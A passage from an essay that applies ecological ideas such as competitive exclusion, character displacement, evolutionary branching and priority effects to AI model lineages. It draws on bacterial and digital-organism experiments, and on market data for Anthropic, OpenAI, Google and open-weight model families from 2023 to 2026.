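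A barrier can also fail to protect a lineage if the market behind it is too small. The earlier developer with fixed training costs could charge $2 an hour if it sold 200 million hours a year. If its home market buys only 20 million, it must charge $6.50, while a foreign rival with the same costs that sells 200 million hours still charges $2. Either customers at home must pay more than three times the rival's price, or the government must cover the difference, which is $90 million a year. If the rival's model is open-weight and can cross the border, local firms can run it themselves, and the barrier then protects those firms without preserving a separate lineage.

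## Can one ancestral model split into coexisting descendants?

Barriers, seasons and enemies can protect lineages that already differ. Competition can create those differences, by making two similar lineages diverge or by splitting one lineage into several.

### How competition drives lineages apart

The biologists William Brown and E. O. Wilson named the first process *character displacement* in 1956. When two similar species meet and compete for the same food, the individuals least like the other species face less competition and leave more young. Over many generations, the species become less alike and their niches overlap less. David Lack found that beak size alone distinguishes two Galápagos ground finches, *Geospiza fortis* and *Geospiza fuliginosa*, on large islands where both live. On smaller islands with only one of them, its beak is intermediate in size.

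Patterns like this can have other causes, and in the 1970s and 1980s critics found the statistics behind many early examples weak. Biologists now look for evidence that the differences are genetic, evolved where the species meet, and match differences in what the species eat.

*Evolutionary branching* begins with a single population. Suppose, in an invented market, that AI jobs range from easy to hard and most are of medium difficulty. Developers improve a lineage until it suits the medium jobs, and it levels off at 100 units of copies. A variant suited to slightly harder jobs could reach only 88 units on its own. If each unit of the common type takes 61 per cent as much work from the variant as another unit of the variant would, the variant's growth when rare, as a share of its maximum rate, is

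1 − 0.61 × 100/88 = 0.31

The variant spreads despite its smaller market because competition is strongest in the middle. A variant suited to slightly easier jobs can spread for the same reason. Types between the two branches then compete with both, so the branches move further apart until the shortage of work at the edges stops them. If the common type took 95 per cent as much work from the variant as from its own copies, the result would be −0.08 and the population would not split.

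Branching also depends on a trade-off, because a variant that did the harder jobs without becoming worse or more expensive at the medium ones would replace its ancestor.

### Bacteria in still and shaken tubes

In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a single "smooth" type in tubes of broth, leaving some tubes still and shaking others. Within three days the still tubes held three main types, and this variety lasted through the ten-day experiment. Smooth cells lived in the broth, "wrinkly spreaders" formed a mat at the surface, where oxygen was plentiful, and "fuzzy spreaders" appeared to settle at the bottom. The shaken tubes produced no new types.

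The researchers then tested whether each type could grow when rare, by mixing it with about a hundred times as many cells of another type for a week. Each type could invade both of the others, except that fuzzy cells could not invade wrinkly ones. All three persisted together anyway, probably because smooth and wrinkly cells kept each other in check. Wrinkly cells lost their advantage when they became common, because the mat grew too heavy and sank.

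Rainey and Travisano tested whether the variety depended on the conditions. They let ten still populations diversify for a week, then used each to start one still and one shaken population. Over the next two weeks, the still populations remained diverse while the shaken ones quickly lost variety. Returning the shaken populations to still conditions restored their variety.

The same species also diversified when later researchers grew it in well-mixed tubes with many different nutrients, so the tubes do not have to stand still. Diversification depended on the environment offering several ways to survive and reproduce.

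The niches that descendants would split into must also be unoccupied. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* reports that *E. coli* colonizing mice with no resident strain of the same species split into types that lasted more than 6,000 generations. When a resident strain was present, one improved variant after another took over the newcomer population. Branching might likewise be harder for a new AI lineage in a market that already has specialists.

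### Two types in one flask

The longest-running experiment of this kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one laboratory strain. Every day, researchers move about 1 per cent of each culture to fresh medium containing a little glucose. With one scarce sugar and thorough mixing, R* theory suggests that a single type should outcompete the rest.

Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced the DNA of all twelve populations every 500 generations for *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection in Temporal Genetic Data* reports that separate branches coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in some populations. New mutations kept taking over within each branch without eliminating the other branches.

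Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explained the best-known case, in which two types of bacteria have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. The L type grows about 20 per cent faster on glucose, but it releases acetate as waste and is slow to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. The S type grows more slowly but switches sooner. When L is common, it leaves more acetate for S, but when L is rare there is less acetate, and L's faster growth on glucose gives it the advantage. The bacteria therefore have two limiting resources, glucose and the acetate they make themselves.

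Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the two types in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and within days the types coexisted stably in every mixture. When they added plenty of acetate to the medium, S no longer depended on L, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate. The two tests removed the proposed cause in different ways and coexistence ended both times, which is strong evidence for the explanation. In the researchers' simulations, adding a third strain always eliminated one of the three.

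Similarly, a fast AI model that writes a lot of flawed code could create work for a slower one that finds the flaws. The two would coexist only if the fast model could not find them as efficiently itself.

*Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* estimates that a new branch took about 16,000 generations on average to appear in the *E. coli* experiment, or about six and a half years of daily transfers. The bacteria in that study's own experiment, which lasted about 3,000 generations, did not branch. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also questions how general stable coexistence is. Diversification in a uniform environment is therefore possible but far from certain.

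### Digital organisms with nine resources

Avida is a system for studying evolution in self-copying computer programs. In one well-known Avida experiment, programs diversified without enemies such as Tierra's parasites, which lived off their neighbours' code. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) started each population with a program that could only copy itself. Mutations could enable its descendants to perform up to nine logic functions. Each function used its own resource and earned the program energy for faster copying, but the reward shrank as more programs used that resource.

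The researchers kept each population at 3,000 programs, mixed them thoroughly, and varied the supply of all nine resources over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each level. They counted species by grouping closely related programs. The number of species was highest at intermediate supply, and no run ended with more than six, although there were nine resources. In one six-species community, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species. One species used a single resource, while another used five. When they turned off mutation, each species could still grow when rare.

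At the lowest supply, the functions took more to perform than they gave back. At the highest, the resources for the simplest functions could support the whole population, so the fastest copier took over. Competition continued despite the abundance because the number of places remained fixed at 3,000.

The splits happened early and lasted, as they did in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation* (2004), another study of digital organisms. Occasionally, though, a new species displaced two existing ones. Avida resembles ecosystem selection more than most AI experiments do, since its programs copy themselves and copying speed determines which survive. But the researchers chose the functions and their rewards, and a genome of 100 instructions leaves little room for general ability.

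### Learners that specialize

More recent experiments use learning programs or language models. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) had eight learners make predictions in six fields, such as cryptocurrency prices, weather and traffic. Each field had four to six conditions, such as a rising or falling market, and five prediction methods. In each of 500 rounds, all the learners faced the same condition and each picked a method. Only the learner with the best result learned from the round.

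Li scored specialization from 0, for a learner that favours no condition, to 1, for a learner that favours only one. The average score was 0.75 when learners received a bonus in their preferred condition, 0.33 without the bonus, and 0.13 when they chose methods at random. Li concludes that competition alone produces specialists. The result without the bonus supports a weaker version of this claim, because a learner's preference then only records the conditions in which it has won and does not affect its choices or rewards.

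Li also calls strict winner-take-all updating a "structural necessity", arguing that softer competition would let learners hedge across conditions. The paper tests no softer rule and leaves rewarding several winners to future work. The accompanying proof aims to show that identical learners are unstable under winner-take-all, but even if it succeeds, they could also be unstable under other rules. The proof also lets learners move to less crowded conditions, whereas in the experiments all learners face the same condition. At least as a general rule about competition, Li's claim is too strong, because *E. coli* and Avida's programs split into specialists although many individuals reproduced at the same time.

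The same eight learners took part throughout this experiment. None of them was copied, and success determined which of them learned. Losing learners also gained no information, whereas AI developers study the rivals that beat them and sometimes distil those rivals' models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a fixed team might divide its work than about how a lineage might split.

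### Words that replace one another

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), the copied items were animal names. Eighty individuals moved around a 16-by-16 grid, each carrying a name from a starting list of 35. When two met, Google's Gemma-2 language model judged which animal was stronger, and the winner's name replaced the loser's. In each step, every name also had a 5 per cent chance of changing to a similar one suggested by the model.

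In ten runs of 300 steps, one name or a group of related names usually took over, including those of blue whales, tigers and extinct sharks. Suzuki and Arita then ran a longer trial of 2,000 steps, with 200 individuals on a 90-by-90 grid. It produced 3,704 different names, and the most common one often made up only 20 to 40 per cent of the population, though the malaria parasite's name reached 60 per cent near the end.

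Suzuki and Arita describe this as coexistence, but a steady supply of new names could explain much of it. At a 5 per cent mutation rate, 200 individuals produce about ten new names per step. Individuals also occupied only about 2 per cent of the larger grid's cells, compared with 31 per cent of the smaller grid's, so strong names spread more slowly. The trial did not test whether a rare name could become more common. It also began with many names, so it does not show one ancestor splitting. Gemma-2 judged the competition and produced the mutations, while the competitors were words with no abilities of their own.

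### Copying that evolves from scratch

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) did not build in copying. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long. When two programs met, a computer ran their combined code, which could overwrite one program with the other. Each grid also had its own task, which was to calculate a particular polynomial. A program that passed a test on this task had a 100 per cent chance of being chosen for a meeting, minus a deduction for the computing steps it used, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance.

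Self-copying programs arose from the random code. The first successful kind used nearly all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as it spread. A more compact kind later replaced it, leaving room for code that solved the tasks. The population converged on one way of copying, while different grids evolved different solutions.

Programs solved many more tasks when 5 per cent of their partners came from the whole population than when the grids were isolated or when half the partners came from elsewhere. Programs that solved harder tasks often descended from programs that had solved particular easier ones.

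This is the closest of the three recent studies to a replicating population, because the programs copied themselves and selection favoured those that did so reliably and passed the test. But Cicala and colleagues created the niches. Programs in different grids rarely had to compete, so the experiment shows descendants adapting to separate places rather than splitting under competition in one place. The solutions were also tiny programs for calculating polynomials, far simpler than general AI systems.

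### Can one general system fill every niche?

The strongest reason to doubt that AI lineages will branch is that a general system can change roles without changing lineage. The same language model can translate a letter when given one instruction and write code when given another. If instructions are not enough, its operator can load an adapter trained for the task. A thousand customers could then each have a specialist, all running on the same base weights.

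Li's figures show how much switching can achieve. The paper rates each method's performance from 0 to 1 in each kind of cryptocurrency market. The table covers two of the five methods, and the averages assume that the four market conditions are equally common.

| Method | Rising | Falling | Sideways | Volatile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term momentum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
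| Betting on a return to the average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Switching between the two | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

No single method averages more than 0.63, but one system that switches between methods reaches 0.83, the best possible score with these methods. Li reports that specialized groups did 26.5 per cent better than learners that all used the single best method. Li acknowledges not comparing the groups with a system that always picks the best method for the condition, so the results do not show that several specialists are better than one flexible learner.

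Cicala and colleagues saw a simple form of switching evolve. When programs that used more computing steps on the test were less likely to meet others, some evolved to stop early during the test but not while copying themselves. They used a value in the computer's memory to tell the two situations apart. Only a minority of runs produced such programs, but they show that even a lineage of 32-byte programs can sometimes fill two roles.

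The counter-argument is weaker where being general involves a trade-off. An *E. coli* cell cannot both grow fastest on glucose and switch fastest to acetate, and Avida's programs needed time for every function they performed. For AI, the most obvious trade-off involves size. Instructions cannot make a large model small enough to run on a phone, and using a large model for an easy task wastes computing power.

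Differences in task alone will often be too weak to split a lineage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs $2 an hour to run and a specialist that does one job equally well costs $0.80. If the specialist costs $5 million to develop, it pays for itself after about 4.2 million hours of work. If the general model's cost then falls to $1 an hour, the specialist saves only 20 cents an hour and needs 25 million hours. The general model also has less idle time, because it can do other work when demand for one job drops. Specialists are therefore most likely to last where there is a lot of similar work, or where the general model is too large for a phone's memory or barred by a hospital's rules.

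### Several versions from one developer

A developer may also release a small, a medium and a large model, or a separate version for programmers. The developer plans these versions, although the result looks like branching, and can set their prices so that they do not take one another's customers. It can also keep an unprofitable version running or withdraw a popular one. The versions' coexistence therefore does not show that each would recover if it became rare.

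The versions may not share an ancestor; the two sizes of Qwen2.5, for example, do not. But a developer may release a version because a rival has left some customers poorly served. Competition has then influenced the developer's plan, much as it influences species' traits in character displacement.

Evidence of branching would be stronger if independent operators could choose freely among descendants of one open-weight model and each descendant regained users after losing most of them. The family trees on Hugging Face show many descendants but not whether they regain lost users.

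## What do the AI models of 2023–2026 show?

No one has tested competitive exclusion by putting two AI models in a closed market to see which survives. The nearest evidence is the commercial record since 2023, which consists of benchmark scores, company accounts, payment data, buyer surveys and download counts. Most of this evidence tracks developers rather than lineages in the strict sense, because outsiders can't tell whether a company trained its newest closed model from scratch or built it from the previous one.

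### How long does a leader last?

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

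A model can't displace many rivals in seven weeks. Under the takeover formula, a model whose copies doubled relative to its rivals' every week would need about 13 weeks to go from 1 to 99 per cent of all copies. Frequent changes of leader can delay exclusion, as with Hutchinson's plankton, but they don't help a developer that has fallen behind and has nothing better to release.

A new leading model sometimes comes from the same developer as the last one. In Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro set successive highs between February and April 2026. Each new leader scored higher than the last, so the changes don't look like a rock-paper-scissors rotation, but a single score per model could not reveal one.

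The count of 17 is also a little uncertain. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, putting Anthropic in the lead for the first time since 2024. In a later version of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, and the ranges of error overlap almost completely. Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, new results can shift the scores of older models and reverse a narrow lead. On a different index in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, and Meta was the third-placed developer.

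### Two companies' revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar services, and by 2026 they were close enough in size to compare directly. The table gives their revenue in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its first-quarter figure was obtained by subtraction. OpenAI's figures come from press reports collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

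| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic ÷ OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.83 |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 1.73 |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 1.70 |

The ratio stayed level in the third quarter because OpenAI's quarterly growth rose from 18 to 49 per cent while Anthropic's fell from 145 to 47 per cent. If Anthropic had kept a constant growth advantage, the ratio would have doubled again, to about 3.6.

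Shares level off like this when rarity helps a competitor and the two approach a stable mixture. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had released competitive models, cut its prices aggressively and put more effort into agents. One quarter of data is too little to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's growth then stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

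The companies also count revenue differently. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic records the full value of certain sales through cloud marketplaces, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The ratios in the table are therefore probably too favourable to Anthropic, though this has less effect on how they changed over time.

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on partly different customers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79 per cent of its revenue from usage-based charges, which are mostly a business arrangement. OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A lineage with its own group of customers is harder to exclude, but this separation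 may be shrinking. In India, the largest market for both companies, downloads of the Claude app rose more than fifteenfold in a year while ChatGPT's fell by 21 per cent, according to figures Asianet Newsable cites.

### The effective number of developers

The revenue figures cover only two companies. For a wider comparison, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs, the interfaces through which a company's software calls a model. The report gives shares for 2025 and 2026, so one source is enough to work out the effective number of developers in each year.

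| Developer | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 0.160 | 55% | 0.303 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 0.073 | 31% | 0.096 |
| Google | 21% | 0.044 | 9% | 0.008 |
| All others, counted as one | 12% | 0.014 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Sum of squares | | 0.291 | | 0.409 |
| Effective number (1 ÷ sum) | | 3.4 | | 2.4 |

Treating the others as one developer slightly understates the diversity. If they were many tiny developers, the numbers would be 3.6 and 2.5. Either way, the market lost the equivalent of one equal-sized competitor in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together gained 19 points, while Google lost 12 and the smaller developers lost 7.

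This is the change one would expect if stronger competitors were excluding weaker ones, and it is probably too large to be drift. If 200 buyers of equal size copied one another's choices at random, a 40 per cent share would typically move by about 3.5 points in one round of decisions, or about 7 points after four rounds. Anthropic's share rose by 15 points. Chance could produce a change that large only if a few big buyers accounted for most of the spending.

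The estimate has a narrow scope. Menlo's report drew on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in a Chinese business daily. API spending excludes consumer subscriptions and free use, where OpenAI is strongest. A company that runs a published model on its own machines may also pay no API fee.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, which comes first in its survey, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in OpenAI, which comes first in its own. a16z found that OpenAI had about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder adds that the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. The two surveys covered different kinds of company, and a16z's 2026 figures are a forecast, but those figures give an effective number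 of 2.8 or 2.9, close to Menlo's. The surveys differ on which developer leads, but in both a few developers take nearly all the money. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* is consistent with this, although it counts only start-ups and so leaves out Google and Meta.

Earlier Menlo figures suggest that business use became more diverse before spending became more concentrated. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's 2024 report, in which OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 34 per cent between 2023 and 2024 and Anthropic's rose from 12 to 24. By mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32 per cent, OpenAI at 25, Google at 20, Meta's Llama at 9 and DeepSeek at 1. The effective number of developers was at most 3.8 in 2023, however the others split the remaining 38 per cent, and at least 4.3 by mid-2025.

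According to a footnote in the mid-2025 report, its shares measure use in working products rather than spending, so they can't be joined to the later series. The drop from 4.3 to 3.4 within 2025 is at least partly due to this change of measure.

### Open-weight families

The clearest case of one group displacing another is among published models. In a March review, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from its site over the previous year, more than any other country's, and had overtaken American models in both monthly and overall downloads. A year earlier, the models with the most "likes" from users had been mainly from Meta's Llama family. By the time of the review, the most-liked models came from several countries, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked first.

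Spending by American companies has shifted even further. 岳 reports that 89 per cent of the money they spend on open models goes to Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi has 61 per cent, DeepSeek 15, Z.ai's GLM 11 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Llama, the most popular American family, has 7 per cent. These shares give an effective number of 2.4 families, the same as for developers in the API market as a whole.

Llama's decline can't be attributed to competition alone, because Meta also changed what it offered. Epoch's table lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available through an API, but lists models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 as having open weights. A model family will lose ground if its developer stops extending it, whether or not a rival is better.

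Alibaba's Qwen is the most successful open family by number of descendants but a minor one by income. Hugging Face lists more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's, more than from Google's and Meta's combined, and over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" counts. Qwen takes 3 per cent of the spending. One likely reason is that many Qwen models are small enough for people to run and modify themselves, while Kimi K3 is so large that most companies would pay someone to host it. Because income funds the training of the next base model, the two measures could lead to different forecasts.

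Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adapt other people's base models, so the growing number of publishers does not mean there are more separate lineages. Downloads are also concentrated in the 200 most popular models, which make up about 0.01 per cent of the total but account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. About half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

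According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can lag by longer. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier.

### Has the cheapest or the best model displaced the rest?

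No single model has taken all the customers, although the R* rule predicts that the one with the lowest break-even price would if all AI work were the same. According to 岳, Menlo put the average price of a million tokens at $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Yet open models had only 19 per cent of American companies' token use, up from 11 per cent a year before, and their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent over the same period.

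These figures are consistent with one another. If 19 tokens in every 100 cost $0.13 per million and the other 81 cost $0.70, the cheaper tokens make up 4.2 per cent of the bill. So open models are gaining in the amount of work done and losing in income. Tokens are the closer measure for questions about the number of running copies, and income is the closer measure for questions about the resources a developer can use to make successors.

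Data from OpenRouter show the same split more sharply. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending, so a token from Anthropic cost about seven times as much as the average token from other suppliers. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, since a company that uses a single supplier has little need for it.

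The best model hasn't displaced the rest either. Axios describes companies using cheap models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keeping expensive ones for the hardest problems. This may be the difference between niches that exclusion theory requires for coexistence. It identifies work that a buyer would give to one model and not the other, so it avoids the circular argument that both kinds must have niches because both survive. But Axios gives no measurements of which tasks go to which models, and a fair test would need them.

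Payment records give better evidence that the same companies buy several models. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, tracks its American customers' payments to AI suppliers. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8 per cent of the businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used platforms that serve many models. Use of these platforms is the best available sign that a business uses open or Chinese models. Of the businesses using them, 85.8 per cent also paid OpenAI, 93.2 per cent paid Anthropic and 96.4 per cent paid at least one of the two, so 82.6 per cent paid both. Their median spending on AI that month was $248 per employee, against $10.59 for all businesses that spent money on AI. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that the share using such platforms rose to 6.1 per cent in July.

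Ordinary businesses often pay two suppliers as well. Big Technology gives Ramp's figures for September 2026, when 55.9 per cent of businesses paid for some AI, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. The last two shares total 84.4 per cent, so at least 28.5 per cent of businesses, about half of those that paid for AI, paid both.

Anthropic's growth on Ramp also seems to have come mostly without displacing OpenAI. In the year to May 2026, Anthropic rose from 12.9 to 41 per cent of businesses while OpenAI went from 38.7 to 39.5, according to *A semmiből jött, de totálisan felforgatta az AI-piacot* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 17 points between the end of 2024 and May 2026, so many of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying another supplier and added Anthropic as a second.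 However, Ramp counts businesses, not dollars, so a company that moves nine tenths of its work to Anthropic and keeps one OpenAI subscription still counts once for each.

The leading developer can also differ between uses. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey in which 162 businesses named the main platform on which they built and coordinated AI agents. OpenAI had 33 per cent, Google 24 and Anthropic 11. Anthropic has the largest share of API spending in Menlo's data, but one of the two companies ahead of it in this survey has only a sixth of its API share.

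Dividing work between cheap and expensive models doesn't guarantee that several developers will last, because one developer can sell both. PYMNTS reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of two others in its range, for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices. The division is also unstable. If open models stay about four months behind, a job that needs an expensive model in January may be routine for a cheap one by May. Developers of expensive models keep their customers only as long as new hard jobs appear or customers want better work on the old ones.

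### Do older models disappear?

Individual models lose prominence quickly. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. That is close to the median time a model leads the Epoch index, which is seven weeks, but the similarity may be a coincidence because one figure measures attention and the other measures scores. Developers often withdraw older closed models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Open models stay in circulation because people keep copies and old software keeps downloading them.

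Developers last much longer than their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the three largest suppliers in Menlo's figures for mid-2025 and still were in September 2026, after each had replaced its main models several times. Among open models, Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek stayed competitive by releasing V3, R1 and V3.2 in succession, while organisations that stopped improving their models tended to lose share quickly.

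This record is awkward to interpret ecologically because the pattern depends on what counts as a competitor. Counting each model gives many rapid replacements, while counting each developer gives a few long-lived rivals whose shares change a lot. Grouping models by descent of weights would be more useful for studying hidden flaws, but nobody outside the company can tell whether one version of a closed model descends from the last. Two companies could each persist for decades while copying each other's methods so closely that few of their original differences remained, much as Microsoft kept a browser after giving up its own browser engine.

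### Why this is weak evidence about exclusion

The first difficulty is that the market is growing quickly, which makes a falling share weaker evidence of exclusion. In Gause's tubes, both species multiplied until the food ran out, and one began to lose only after that. Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $8.5 billion in 2024, $33 billion in 2025 and $176.8 billion by September 2026. If API spending grew as fast as the total, 5.4-fold in the last year, Google's API sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21 to 9 per cent. Menlo also estimates that 55 per cent of AI spending did not come from existing budgets for software or labour.

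The expansion may be slowing. Spending on tokens did not grow in Ramp's data in August and September 2026, according to Big Technology, and OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat in October and November. Anthropic's growth slowed too, though 47 per cent in a quarter is still very fast (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Evidence from a flat market would be much more informative than anything from the first three years, but two flat months in one payments company's data are only a hint that the market is flattening.

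The second difficulty is that investors pay part of the cost. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to the account PYMNTS cites, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Landymore gives a loss of $13.5 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, or about three cents for every dollar it earned. With subsidies this large, gaining customers is weak evidence of efficiency. Much of the spending also goes to training future models, so these losses do not show whether either company loses money on the copies it runs now.

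Some of the funding links rivals directly. According to Financial Express, Google, which sells its own models, agreed to buy shares in Anthropic alongside Microsoft, Nvidia and others. If Google's models lose customers to Anthropic, Google recovers part of the loss as a shareholder. It therefore has less reason to compete for every customer, whereas competing species of *Paramecium* have no stake in each other's success.

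People also decide what gets copied, and they have reasons besides price and quality. In the 2024 survey that Willison quotes, companies that changed models said they did so for security and safety (46 per cent), price (44), performance (42) and new abilities (41). Companies cited these four motives almost equally often, and a model that is second-best on one can be best on another. The survey can't show whether these preferences protect rare suppliers, because a buyer worried about security may well choose the biggest supplier.

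Developers learn from one another. When a lagging company catches up, its lineage may have had a niche, or the company may only have copied a better method in time. Open models' short lag behind closed ones suggests that useful methods spread within months. Gause could treat each *Paramecium* species' abilities as fixed during the experiment because the weaker species could not adopt its rival's way of feeding. AI developers can adopt their rivals' methods, so today's ranking is a poor estimate of next year's fitness difference.

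The growth-when-rare test needs evidence that each competitor can gain share when its share is small. There is some evidence for Anthropic, which rose from 12 per cent of business use in 2023, when OpenAI had half, to the largest share. The growth of the market doesn't explain this gain, because Anthropic's share rose as well as its sales. No one knows whether OpenAI could do the same from 12 per cent, because it has never fallen that low.

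Google's API business is the closest to such a case. If spending stops growing and Google's share recovers from 9 per cent while Anthropic and OpenAI hold the rest, that would be evidence that a large developer gains some advantage when it becomes rare. The evidence would be stronger if Google won the customers without selling below cost, since its other businesses could cover such losses for many years.

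## Could an early leader shut out every rival?

A developer that has lost share can recover only if being small does not hold it back. If lineages do better as they become more common, an established one can keep out a newcomer that would have beaten it on equal terms. This is a priority effect, which Chesson's theory predicts when niche overlap exceeds 1.

### How large a start does a newcomer need?

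The earlier equation for frequency dependence can describe this case if its term c is negative. Suppose a newcomer has a basic growth advantage of 0.05 over the incumbent and c is −0.10. If x is the newcomer's share, its actual advantage is

0.05 − 0.10(1 − 2x) = 0.20x − 0.05

At a share of 1 per cent the newcomer loses ground, at 25 per cent it holds steady, and above that it takes over the whole market. The incumbent would also fail if it became rare, so the two cannot coexist, and their starting shares determine which one survives. The newcomer could still win from a smaller share if its basic advantage were above 0.10, which would let it grow from any size, or if a rich backer gave the product away until its share passed 25 per cent.

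In nature, pollinators carry yeasts into the nectar of flowers that last about a week, so chance helps decide which species arrives first. *Phylogenetic relatedness and the strength of priority effects in nectar yeast communities* describes a laboratory experiment on arrival order with most of the yeasts found in the nectar of one Californian shrub. According to *Niche-based predictions*, a Stanford research group's summary, priority effects (the effects of arrival order) were stronger between closer relatives, but the species' characteristics predicted their strength twice as well as relatedness did. Close relatives probably need similar things from the nectar, so the first to arrive leaves less for the second.

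By analogy, a newcomer would have the most trouble displacing an established AI model if it did the same work for the same customers. But in a flower that wilts within days, a late-arriving yeast may run out of time rather than be permanently excluded. Jiang (2017) also writes in *Understanding historical contingency in community assembly* that arrival order matters "frequently, but not always".

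### Arthur's queue of buyers

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how small accidents can decide which technology takes a market. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

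Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers initially value model A at 5 points more than model B, and writers value B at 3 points more than A. Each purchase adds 0.1 points to a model's value for later buyers, perhaps because more users attract more tools. New writers start choosing A once it leads by more than 30 purchases, and new programmers start choosing B once it leads by more than 50. After either change, every new buyer chooses the leading model, so its lead can only grow.

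Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A wins if its lead reaches 31 before B's reaches 51, which has a probability of 51/82, or about 62 per cent. The contest lasts an average of 31 × 51, or about 1,600, purchases. A lead of 31 after 1,600 purchases gives A only 51 per cent of sales to date, but the market is already locked in.

The winning technology may not be the better one. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each purchase, while technology B is worth 9 but would gain 0.3 with each purchase. Every buyer chooses A. After 100 purchases A is worth 20 points, while B would have been worth 39 if everyone had bought it. B is still worth only 9 to the next buyer, so a subsidy of 5 points would not make it the better choice. Arthur warned that a large subsidy could drive out the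 dominant technology.

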